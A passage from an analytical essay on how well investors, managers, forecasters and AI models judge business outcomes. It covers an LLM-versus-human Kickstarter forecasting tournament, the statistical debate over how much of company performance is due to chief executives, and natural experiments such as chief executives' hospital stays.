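Professional investors also disagree about start-ups. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, obtained more than 18,500 scores that staff at an American venture capital firm gave to about 7,000 applicants to its start-up programme. If the firm had relied on each applicant's lowest pre-interview score, almost half of the companies it eventually backed might not have reached the first interview. At the first stage, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity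 or school gave scores 8% to 11% higher than other judges gave the same company, and those scores predicted the company's performance less well.

The firm chose better companies when staff interviewed founders together before each gave a score. Fitzgerald and Ray attribute this partly to the questions, which dealt more with the business when colleagues were in the room. Consensus decisions picked better companies on average, but letting a single enthusiast decide may have been better at finding the rare huge success. Unlike the MIT mentors' replies, these scores decided who received money and help, so the chosen companies' results reflect the firm's support as well as its skill at picking them.

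### Thirty crowdfunding campaigns

The newest contest tests managers against artificial intelligence. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money in autumn 2025 on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to bring a proposed product to market. They produced a summary of about 500 words for each project, without names or the sums pledged so far. The forecasters predicted which projects would raise the most, and the researchers posted the predictions online before they knew the final results.

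The researchers gave the task to 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. They also had 346 managers make three comparisons each and combined the results into a single ranking. Three people with MBA training and experience in fields such as banking or venture capital ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without computers.

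A rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one. With 30 projects, random guesses would give a correlation of 0 on average, with a standard error of 1/√29, or about 0.19. The table adds a rough 95% range for the true figure behind each result.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Rough 95% range | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 | 79% |
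| Best investor | 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.70 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | −0.32 to 0.39 | 52% |

The scores of the weakest investor and the managers were consistent with chance. The best model clearly beat the managers, but a gap as large as its lead over the best investor would arise by luck about 6% of the time. The best model and the best investor were each the top scorer in a group, so some of each score is probably luck. The average across all 19 models, 0.51, is a fairer figure because it doesn't depend on picking a winner, and it is still higher than any human score. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 other projects, without human competitors, the models' correlations were slightly lower and their order changed a good deal, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two rankings.

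Three comparisons are far too few to judge any one manager's skill. The tournament also lacks a simple benchmark, but one can be built from the researchers' list of projects. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, software or websites. Ranking every physical product above every digital one, with no ranking within either group, gives a correlation of 0.63 with the money raised. That is higher than every human score and close to the scores of the best models. Nobody recorded this rule in advance, though, and it is easy to find a rule that fits 30 known results. Still, anyone familiar with Kickstarter might have guessed that its users prefer gadgets, and favouring gadgets may explain much of the models' success.

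Another of the study's measures depends almost entirely on two projects. Pledges ranged from $10 to $481,926, and two physical products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the top five projects. The managers' five favourites raised 85% of the top five's total, compared with 50% for the best investor's, because the managers chose both products and the investor chose only one. A random list of five would include both about once in 44 tries. The managers may have been good at judging what other people would buy, or they may have been lucky with two products.

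Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. The researchers call this the augmentation trap (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*), but it may only result from giving both rankings equal weight. The investors' rankings correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.58 with those of the top models. If the correlation for this pair was 0.5, the best weighting would reach about 0.75, so the investor would add almost nothing; if it was 0.2, the best weighting would reach about 0.80. Finding the right weights would take far more than 30 projects.

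Crowdfunding is also a small part of strategy. A campaign's result depends on what thousands of strangers think of a web page within a few weeks, so no rival responds and the managers do not have to carry anything out. A company can raise $400,000 in a campaign and still lose money making the product. Csaszar told Smelser that the researchers do not claim machines have overtaken people in strategy as they did in chess. However, the models in the tournament all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

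### What consumers will buy

The managers' success with the two most popular gadgets fits an older finding about household products. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2014) compared sales of products from Quirky, a company that developed ideas sent in by the public, with ratings of the original ideas. Consumers said how likely they would be to buy each product, and marketing and product development specialists guessed how many units it would sell. The consumers' ratings predicted sales better than the specialists' guesses, and ratings from as few as 20 consumers were reliable.

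According to the American Marketing Association's *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (2017), ideas that scored one standard deviation higher with consumers, less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, sold 51% more. The raters did not know the products, so hindsight could not help them. But the study covers only ideas that Quirky had chosen to make and sell, so it cannot show how well consumers or specialists would have judged the others. The comparison between the two groups also slightly favours consumers, because they only had to report their own tastes.

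Marketing professionals have done poorly when asked to predict other people's behaviour. In 1991 J. Scott Armstrong took 105 hypotheses from studies in a leading journal of consumer research and asked people which way the results had gone. Marketing practitioners were right 58.2% of the time, high-school students 56.6% and academics in the field 51.3%. Armstrong concluded that no group had beaten chance. The practitioners may have had some skill that the test was too small to confirm, since reliably telling a 58% hit rate from a coin toss takes about 240 separate hypotheses. Published findings are also harder to guess than everyday consumer behaviour, because journals favour surprising results.

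Nicole Hartnett and three colleagues (2016) gave marketers a task closer to their work, asking them which television advertisements had been better at increasing sales. The marketers were right about half the time, about what they would get by guessing. The advertisements had all been through the usual process of selection and revision, which may have removed the obviously bad ones. Advertising's effect on sales is also hard to measure, and measurement errors make good judges look worse. If the sales data identified the better of two advertisements only 75% of the time, a marketer who was right 70% of the time would appear to be right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25).

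### Changes tested on live users

Online companies can measure the effect of a decision much more precisely. They show a change to a random half of their users and the old version to the other half, then compare a measure chosen beforehand, such as purchases per visitor. Because the split is random, the old version's results show what would have happened without the change, which executives almost never see.

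Most ideas fail these tests. Ronny Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's testing programme, reported with colleagues in 2009 that about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they targeted, another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. In 2022 Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer collected lower success rates of about 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google's advertising business, and 8% in Airbnb's search.

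Some of those successes are false discoveries. A test with the usual settings passes 2.5% of useless changes and 80% of useful ones, so if 10% of ideas pass, between a fifth and a quarter of those that pass do so by luck.

A success rate of 10% should be compared with the rate for changes picked at random, not with a coin toss, because most random changes to a polished website would do nothing or cause harm. The rate also tends to fall as a product improves, because earlier teams have already made the obvious improvements. The teams were still overconfident. People rarely build a feature they expect to fail, yet at several of these companies about nine in ten features did not deliver the improvement their teams wanted.

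Companies also misjudge which ideas are worth trying first. Kohavi and Stefan Thomke (2017) describe a Bing employee's suggestion for a different way to display advertising headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

These tests measure ideas very well but provide little evidence about the skill of the individuals who propose them. If one product manager's ideas succeed 15% of the time and the usual rate is 10%, it would take about 250 ideas to show the difference reliably, or more than 12 years for someone who tests 20 a year. A team of ten equally good people could show it in about 15 months.

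### Forecasters who stayed accurate

The clearest demonstration of individual skill comes from forecasting world events. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in which teams predicted political, economic and security events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and his colleagues ran with thousands of volunteers, won the tournament. The superforecasters came from this project.

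Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in their 2015 book that people's accuracy in one year had a correlation of about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. Researchers have found no correlation nearly as high for economists or fund managers. Each year, about 70% of the superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, perhaps partly because they worked in elite teams. The other 30% dropped out of the top group, which showed the expected regression to the mean.

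In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the project's data, which cover 498 questions over four seasons. They too found that forecasters' accuracy in the previous year was the best predictor of their accuracy in the next, better than habits such as how much they changed their forecasts with each update.

Several features of the tournament made this skill detectable. Each season had more than 100 questions, and most had an answer within months. Forecasters gave probabilities and could revise them as news came in. Karvetski and colleagues also scored each person against others who had answered the same question, so nobody gained by choosing easy ones. Almost anyone could join, so skill varied much more than among people who have survived years of selection in a bank.

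The number of questions probably mattered most. If a forecaster answered about 100 a year, a reliability of 0.65 means that luck and lasting skill contribute equally after 54 questions. Reliability is then questions / (questions + 54), so an executive who made 20 decisions in five years would have a reliability of 0.27. This estimate is generous because it assumes that executives' decisions are as easy to score as the tournament's questions and that executives differ as much in skill as the volunteers did.

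### Scoring the reasoning instead of the result

If outcomes arrive too slowly, evaluators can judge the thinking behind a prediction instead. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project often explained their numbers in a few sentences. Karvetski and colleagues listed 60 patterns that might appear in these explanations, such as using past frequencies, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling, and recorded beforehand whether they expected each one to help or hurt. A language model then checked each of 55,463 explanations for all 60 patterns, and the researchers combined the results into one score.

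For a single forecast, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19, which is small but higher than that of any other indicator tested, including the forecaster's accuracy in the previous year. For a forecaster's whole season, the correlation was 0.51. Older methods of text analysis, such as counting types of words, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. The score was better at identifying probable poor performers than at separating the best from the good, so a company could use it to decide whose forecasts to check, but not whom to promote to chief forecaster.

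People were worse than the language model at judging a forecast's accuracy from its explanation. Tournament participants rated each other's explanations, and on the same sample their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of a single forecast, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. The participants gave higher ratings to longer explanations, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Boards that prefer longer strategy documents may be making the same mistake.

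The language model might have been trained on text that revealed the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events, and so given higher scores to explanations that pointed the right way. To check this, the researchers used the same scoring on a separate set of forecasts about events too recent to be in the training data. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46, so training on the outcomes cannot explain much of the result.

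The method needs only one written explanation and no track record, which would suit a company that makes a few large decisions a year. But the researchers needed thousands of forecasts with known outcomes to find which patterns mattered, and those forecasts were mainly about world affairs. The patterns that identify good election forecasts may not identify good arguments for buying a rival company. Managers who knew how the scoring worked could also learn to write explanations that score well without thinking any better.

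## How much of company performance is tied to the chief executive

Few chief executives leave scored forecasts, but every listed company reports its profits each year and names its chief executive. Management researchers use these records to estimate the CEO effect, the share of the variation in company performance that a statistical model attributes to who was chief executive. The estimates draw on thousands of companies over decades, far more data than one executive's career provides. They mainly show how much chief executives differ as a group, and are a poor guide to whether any particular one is good.

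### Splitting up the differences

The technique is called variance decomposition. Researchers usually measure performance by return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of the value of everything the company owns. Suppose two companies each change their chief executive after the second year and have the following returns on assets.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
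| Company A | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Company B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The average of all eight figures is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 60. Company A averages 7 and company B averages 3, each 2 points from the overall average. The difference between the companies therefore accounts for 8 × 2² = 32 of the 60, or 53%.

Company A averaged 9 under its first chief executive and 5 under its second. Each is 2 points from the company's average of 7, which over four years comes to 4 × 2² = 16. Company B's chiefs were each 1 point from its average, which comes to 4 × 1² = 4. The CEO effect is then 20 out of 60, or 33%. The remaining 8, or 13%, is year-to-year variation under the same chief, which the model does not explain.

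In real studies, researchers first account for differences between calendar years, because a recession hurts nearly everybody, then differences between industries, then companies, and finally chiefs. The order matters because most chiefs run only one company. If chiefs came before companies in the example, they would get 52 of the 60. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016) reports that moving chiefs to the front raised their share from 18.0% to 52.8% in American data. Putting chiefs last is the cautious choice, because if a company has always picked excellent chiefs, the model counts their work as part of the company's effect.

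A CEO effect of 15% means that differences between chief executives account for 15% of the variance in company performance, though people often misread it as the share of profits that chiefs produce. If return on assets has a standard deviation of 10 points, its variance is 100, and chiefs account for 15 of that, which is a standard deviation of 3.9 points. At a company with $1 billion of assets, a chief one standard deviation better than average would then add $39 million a year to profits, so even a modest-looking CEO effect would be worth a lot of money if it were real.

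### Estimates since 1972

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor made the first well-known estimate in 1972. They studied 167 large American companies from 1946 to 1965 and attributed 14.5% of the variation in profit margins to their leaders. Later American studies, listed in Hambrick and Quigley's *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (2013), give estimates from 8.7% to 31.6%, most of them between 10% and 20%. Quigley and Graffin put the most common figure near 15%.

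Estimates of the CEO effect differ partly because researchers use different methods. In 2007 Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick analysed the same 108 American companies in two ways and got a CEO effect on return on assets of 13.4% with one and 30.4% with the other. Estimates also differ by industry and country. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger effect among makers of soap and toiletries than among shipbuilders, and Crossland and Hambrick found a much larger one in American companies than in Japanese ones. A shipbuilder's chief executive may have fewer ways to make the company different from its rivals.

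Quigley and Hambrick (2014), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, studied whether the share of performance tied to the chief executive changed in 1,015 American companies from 1950 to 2009. The title of chief executive was rare before the mid-1970s, so they searched newspapers and old registers to find out who had been in charge. The table shows how they divided the variation in return on assets.

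| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

Quigley and Hambrick found that the CEO effect doubled on one measure of performance and rose on two others. They suggest that it grew because shareholders pushed CEOs into bolder strategies, competition sped up, and CEOs had more options, such as moving production abroad. They think the press may have paid more attention to CEOs over the decades they studied partly because CEOs had come to matter more.

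### What the method finds in pure noise

The unexplained share in the table also doubled. This matters because the method will show a CEO effect even where chief executives make no difference.

Take 20 companies over 20 years, each with four chiefs who serve five years. Let every year's profit be a random number. There are 400 figures, which can vary around their overall average in 399 independent ways, since anyone who knows the average and 399 of the figures can work out the last one. (Statisticians call these degrees of freedom.) In the same way, each company's four chiefs can vary around the company's average in three ways, or 60 ways across the 20 companies. Pure noise spreads evenly over all of them, so the share that the model assigns to chiefs is, on average,

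(chiefs − companies) / (figures − 1) = (80 − 20) / 399 = 15%.

This is also the figure researchers had settled on for real chief executives. A larger sample of companies does not reduce it. With 2,000 companies, the sum becomes 6,000 / 39,999, which is still 15%.

Shorter tenures make the problem worse, because luck affects a two-year average more than a ten-year one. Profits that carry over from one year to the next also make it worse. A company that wins a big contract by luck may profit from it for several years, most of them under the same chief, so good and bad luck cancel out less within a tenure. The table shows the CEO effect in the 20 companies when each year's luck is independent, and when half of each year's deviation from the average carries over into the next.

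| Years each chief serves | CEO effect, fresh luck every year | CEO effect, half carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 2 | 45% | 61% |

A chief who serves only one year is the extreme case, because that chief's average is the year's profit and the model leaves nothing unexplained. Counting one chief as several has a similar effect. Lieberson and O'Connor must have done this in some cases, because they recorded a new leader whenever a company changed either its president or its chairman.

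### The dispute over chance

Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that researchers had been crediting chief executives with results that were due to luck. In data on about 1,400 large American companies from 1993 to 2012, Fitza found a CEO effect of 17.7%, in line with earlier work. Fitza then kept the same companies, years and chief executives but replaced the profits with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Over 100 repetitions, the CEO effect averaged 13.3%. After subtracting a figure at the upper end of the random results, Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be told apart from chance. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication for insurers, reported that more than 70% of the CEO effect might be due to chance, which is consistent with 13.3 divided by 17.7, or about 75%.

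Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with almost the same companies, but left out chief executives who had served only one year. Their sample had 20,348 yearly figures for 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. The formula for noise predicts a CEO effect of 2,228 / 20,347, or 11.0%, and their simulations gave the same figure. They then tried two methods that allow for luck.

| | Real profits | Random numbers |
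|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted for the number of chiefs | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The adjustment in the third row lowers the explained share by the amount that useless information would add on average. A multilevel model estimates how much chiefs' averages would differ through yearly luck alone and attributes only the excess to the chiefs. If yearly luck has a variance of 100, the five-year averages of identical chiefs would have a variance of 100 / 5 = 20. If the real averages have a variance of 35, the model attributes the extra 15 to the chiefs.

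Quigley and Graffin were right that Fitza's subtraction removes too much. Fitza's random data was all noise, but real profits also reflect lasting differences between industries and companies, so noise makes up a smaller share of their variation. In Quigley and Graffin's real data, 44.4% of the variation was unexplained, spread across 16,702 degrees of freedom. If the chief executives' 2,228 degrees of freedom contained only noise at the same rate, they would account for 44.4% × 2,228 / 16,702, or 5.9% of the variation. That leaves about 12 of the original 18 percentage points, compared with Fitza's four or five.

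By the same arithmetic, luck explains part of the rise since 1950. The unexplained share doubled, so chance differences between chiefs would have doubled too. If the average company had two chiefs in each 20-year period, luck would account for about 2.6 points of the 7.8% in the first period and 5.5 points of the 15.7% in the last. That increase would be about three of the eight points by which the effect grew. Quigley and Hambrick's multilevel estimates, which allow for this kind of luck, also rose, from 13.8% to 22.9%.

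Both sides had treated each year's luck as independent of the previous year's. Quigley and Graffin admitted that they had not dealt with luck that lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure, such as the recall of faulty ignition switches that Mary Barra inherited at General Motors. They thought such events would cancel out over many chief executives, because luck may hide a distinctive one as easily as it makes an ordinary one look distinctive.

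That argument fails for a measure of spread. Suppose half of all chiefs add 2 points to profitability and the other half subtract 2, for a variance of 4. If good or bad luck then adds or subtracts 1 point for each chief's whole tenure, their results are +3, +1, −1 and −3 in equal numbers, and the variance rises to 5. Luck makes some chiefs look more ordinary than they are, but it still increases the spread and therefore the measured CEO effect.

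Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method. The 20 imaginary companies show how this could happen. If half of each year's luck carries over to the next, a multilevel model that assumes each year's luck is independent attributes about 27% of the variation in performance to the chief executives, even though all of it is noise. That is more than the 21.8% Quigley and Graffin found in real companies, so their result does not rule out luck of this kind.

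But the model can also allow for luck that carries over from one year to the next. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) did this in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* and concluded that Fitza's second claim was unwarranted too. Their method may even understate the effect of chief executives. If a good decision in a chief's first year improves performance for three years and then its effect fades, the model can count the improvement as carried-over luck.

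Quigley and Graffin mention in passing an analysis that gives another reason to think some of the effect is real. When they credited each chief with the company's profits from one year later, the CEO effect rose slightly. With a delay of two or three years, it fell substantially. If the effect were only lasting luck, unrelated to who was in charge, moving the boundaries between chiefs by a few years would make little difference. So something does seem to change at about the time that companies change chiefs. The new chief may not be the cause, however, since boards often dismiss a chief after a bad run, and the company's luck may then improve by itself.

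### Judging chiefs by what they inherited

Hambrick and Quigley think the standard method understates how much chief executives affect company performance. It compares each chief with the company's average over the whole period, which includes the chief's own years and those of successors who may have benefited from the chief's work. Suppose a company has four chiefs who serve five years each. It earns 2% a year under the first. Under the second, its return rises from 2% to 10% in yearly steps of 2 points, and it stays at 10% under the last two. The company's average is 7%, but the chief who rescued it averaged 6%, so the method makes that chief look bad. Hambrick and Quigley found that the standard method rated Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, as a poor chief executive.

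Their alternative, which they call "CEO in Context", compares a company's results under a chief executive with its state when that person took over and with the results of similar companies over the same period. They applied it to 830 chief executives and found a much larger CEO effect than the standard method gives. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) generally confirmed the large effect in a much bigger sample. But the effect shrank markedly after the adjustment for the number of chief executives, and it was sensitive to company size and length of tenure. Rönkkö and his co-authors go further and call the recent findings of a much larger effect spurious.

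Comparing a company's performance with its level when the chief executive took over can mislead, because that starting level partly reflects luck. Profits usually recover after an unusually bad year whatever a new chief executive does, just as a fund manager's results tend to fall back after an unusually good one. Comparing the company with similar companies does not fix this, since the bad luck may have affected only that company.

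### Whether knowing the chief helps to predict profits

All these studies measure how well a model fits the data used to build it. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, applied a stricter test. They trained machine-learning models on part of a dataset covering 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years, then used them to predict results that were not in the training data. Fitting noise in the training data does not help with this, because the noise does not repeat. Adding information about the chief executive to information about the company did not substantively improve the predictions. The result was the same across close to 100 models.

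The test shows that knowing a company's chief executive is of little use for forecasting its profits, but it is weaker evidence that chiefs do not matter. The sample has only 534 more chiefs than companies, so at least 711 of the 1,245 companies had the same chief throughout, unless some chiefs ran several companies. In those cases the chief's name gives the model no information beyond the company's name. Where the chief did change, the model had only a few years of noisy data for estimating how good the new one was.

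*Contextualized CEO Effect*, an undated seminar paper at the Chinese business school CEIBS, uses software that turns text into numbers to feed a neural network chiefs' biographies and descriptions of their companies' circumstances. Adding this text raised the explained share of variation in results the network had not been trained on by 3.54 percentage points, and by more when the economy was uncertain and in heavily regulated industries. Not all of this gain can be a CEO effect, because some of the text describes the company, and a description of a company's troubles would help to predict its profits whoever was running it.

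### Managers who change companies

If a chief has worked for only one company, it is hard to say which of the two deserves the credit. One way out is to follow people who move. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, found slightly over 500 senior executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. The group included finance chiefs and heads of divisions as well as chief executives. For each policy, such as borrowing or buying other companies, Bertrand and Schoar estimated

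policy = company's usual level + year's level + company's current circumstances + manager's effect + chance.

Bertrand and Schoar studied managers who had worked at more than one company. If each company had, for example, borrowed more than usual while a manager was there, they treated this as part of the manager's style. Adding the managers to the model raised the explained share of variation in the number of acquisitions by about 11 percentage points, and in return on assets by more than 5. Managers also differed widely from one another. The companies made about 0.7 acquisitions a year on average, and a manager at the 25th percentile of effects lowered that by 0.49, while one at the 75th raised it by 0.44. For return on assets, the effects were about 3 percentage points down and 3 up.

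The most persuasive evidence came from comparing the two companies where each manager had worked. If a manager's first company had borrowed 1 percentage point more than the model predicted, the second borrowed about half a point more. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the test as if the managers had joined the second company three years earlier, the link nearly vanished, so the companies had not begun to change before the managers arrived. Profits might differ because some managers flatter their accounts, so the researchers also looked at operating cash flow, which is harder to manipulate. Chief executives still differed on this measure, but the differences among finance chiefs and other executives were not statistically significant.

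Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the managers had caused the differences. Companies don't hire at random. A board that wants to expand may look for someone known for buying companies and wait until that person arrives to do it. People who move between top jobs are also unusual. Alison Mackey found that chief executives who had run two companies had been distinctly successful at the first, which was presumably why the second wanted them.

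Later research has cast doubt on whether these styles exist. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, reasoned that if chiefs have styles, a company's policies should change unusually much whenever one replaces another, even if the board had not wanted a change. They found no unusual changes after departures the company had not chosen, such as deaths. Changes were unusually large after other departures, and larger still when the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards can change a company's direction by choosing a different kind of chief. But the paper also found that managers did not seem to take their styles with them to new employers, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar's comparison of first and second jobs.

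They also argued that the standard statistical test, the F-test, is the wrong tool for detecting styles. In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where the managers had never worked, and so could not have had any influence. The results were generally about as strong as with the real data. The gains in explained variation are therefore poor evidence of style, for much the same reason that noise produces a CEO effect. Jarosiewicz and Ross allow that managers may have styles too complex to show up in financial figures.

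### Harm, fit and timing

Even if further work established a real CEO effect of 15%, it would not show that chief executives have good judgement, because the calculation squares every difference and so counts harm the same as benefit. If return on assets has a variance of 60, a CEO effect of 15% is a variance of 9. That would result if half of chief executives raised return on assets by 3 percentage points and half lowered it by 3. It would also result if nine in ten were interchangeable and the tenth lowered it by 10 points a year. In the second case, boards would gain a great deal by avoiding terrible chief executives but nothing by paying extra for a brilliant one.

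A chief executive's effect on performance can also come from how well they suit the company. A cost-cutter may do well at a bloated manufacturer and badly at a software company that needs new ideas. Bertrand and Schoar point out that a company whose strategy never changed would keep hiring the same kind of person, so its chiefs would show no differences in style, however much they influenced it. Where chiefs do differ because the company's needs have changed, some of the good judgement is the board's, for seeing what was needed and finding the right person.

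Timing is harder to separate out, because the standard method removes the effect of booms that lift the whole economy but not of those that lift one industry for a few years. Suppose a shipping company has three chief executives who serve five years each, and it earns 4%, then 16% during a boom in freight rates, then 4% again, as do its rivals. The second chief executive will appear 8 points better than the company's average of 8%, and the other two 4 points worse. Comparing all three with rival shipping companies over the same years, as Hambrick and Quigley recommend, would remove the effect of the boom. It would also remove any credit the second chief executive deserved for ordering ships before the boom, if the rivals had ordered them too.

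## What happens when a chief executive dies, falls ill or is replaced

Researchers cannot tell from models of company profits whether a new chief executive improved the results or arrived when they were already improving. They have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance, such as an illness, a sudden death or the sex of a child, affects who runs a company.

The results bear on three claims that people often treat as one: that a company needs somebody in charge, that it does better under some chiefs than others, and that the difference comes from judgement the board could have recognised before hiring. The third is the most useful to a board. Each of the first two can be true without the one after it. A company might suffer badly without a chief even if a hundred other people could do the job equally well, and chiefs might differ a great deal in ways that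 nobody can see until the results arrive.

### Why ordinary changes of chief mislead

Boards tend to replace chiefs after bad results. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes a study that estimated how often chiefs leave when results are good and attributed all departures above that rate to poor performance. By that measure, close to half of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Earlier researchers had classed only 20% as forced.

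Bad results are partly due to bad luck, which usually passes. Suppose a group of companies earns an average return on assets of 8% a year, and all their chief executives are equally good. Chance gives each company's return a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Boards dismiss the chief executive after any year with a return below 2%, which happens to each company about one year in 15. The table shows the average return of the companies that dismissed their chief executives.

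| | Year of dismissal | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good successor, fresh luck every year | 0.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Equally good successor, half of each year's luck carries over | 0.2% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Successor who lowers returns by 2 points, half of luck carries over | 0.2% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 5.0% |

Dismissing the chief executive seems to work every time. Profits rise for three years even under a successor who is worse than the old chief, and that successor would probably get the credit for a turnaround.

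Researchers can account for this automatic recovery by comparing the companies with others that had an equally bad year and kept their chiefs. The comparison is imperfect because a board may keep its chief when it knows the trouble is temporary. But boards do not always make that distinction. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures from 1993 to 2009. Chiefs were significantly more likely to lose their jobs after a shock had hurt their whole group of comparable companies, which no single chief could have caused.

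Football clubs can use "expected goals" to help separate bad luck from bad leadership. The statistic measures the quality of a team's scoring chances, which depends less on luck than the final score does. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used it to identify European coaches whose teams had played badly. Dismissing those coaches improved later results compared with those of similar teams that kept their coaches. So replacing a leader can help when the leader is part of the problem, but company boards have no equally good way to tell.

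### Chiefs in hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked 12,753 Danish firms to their chief executives' hospital records from 1996 to 2012. They compared each firm's results when its chief was in hospital with its results at other times under the same chief. A 10-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

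Chiefs probably missed far more than ten days of work. Danish employees who did not go into hospital missed an average of seven days of work a year, while those who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39. The half point is therefore better understood as the loss from several weeks without a fully working chief.

The results held for illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, so failing companies making their chiefs ill probably doesn't explain them. They also held for the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment until a quiet period at work. Chiefs of thriving companies might hurry back to work, which would also link short stays to high profits. To rule this out, the researchers predicted each chief's stay from how often the same condition led to long stays across Denmark, and again found that longer stays hurt profits.

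The study is good evidence that a company needs somebody in charge. It cannot show that one chief is better than another, because it compares each chief's presence with the same chief's absence. A firm could suffer while its chief was away even if any other chief would have done the job just as well. The harm was greater where chiefs were younger or highly educated, and in family firms and firms without boards. Those chiefs may have contributed more, or their firms may have had nobody to stand in for them.

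The loss may not have much to do with judgement either. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught, describes the firms as small and medium-sized, and in a small firm the chief may also be the main salesperson. An earlier paper with the same title, *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), found that performance also declined when a chief's spouse, parent or child died. It found no such link for deaths of board members. A grieving chief has the same ability as before but less attention, so attention alone must affect performance.

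### Firms whose chief had a firstborn son

*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) covers 5,334 Danish firms that changed chief executives between 1994 and 2002. A third of them chose a relative of the departing chief. Firms that hired an outsider improved their profitability by 1.3 percentage points relative to their industries, while those that chose a relative did not significantly improve. That improvement could be the recovery shown in the table above, because the firms that hired outsiders had been less profitable before the change.

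The researchers therefore used the sex of the departing chief's first child, which is a matter of chance. A relative was chosen as successor in 39% of firms where the first child was a boy, compared with 29.4% where it was a girl. The two groups of firms were similar in size, age and profitability before the change. Afterwards, profitability fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points in the firms where the first child was a boy, relative to the others.

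This gap understates the effect of choosing a relative, because most firms would have made the same choice whatever the sex of the child. Only about one firm in ten (39% minus 29.4%, or 9.6%) chose a relative because the firstborn was a boy. If those firms account for the whole gap, the effect on them is

0.8 / 0.096 ≈ 8 percentage points.

The researchers' estimates vary with the method, and their summary gives a fall of at least 4 points.

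A typical loss of 8 points is hard to believe, since the average firm in the study earned only 6.5% on its assets. Dividing by 0.096 also multiplies any chance error in the gap about tenfold, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate applies only to families who would hand the firm to a relative if their first child was a boy but not if it was a girl. Such families may care more about tradition than profit. In industries where family succession was common, the researchers found no statistically significant harm.

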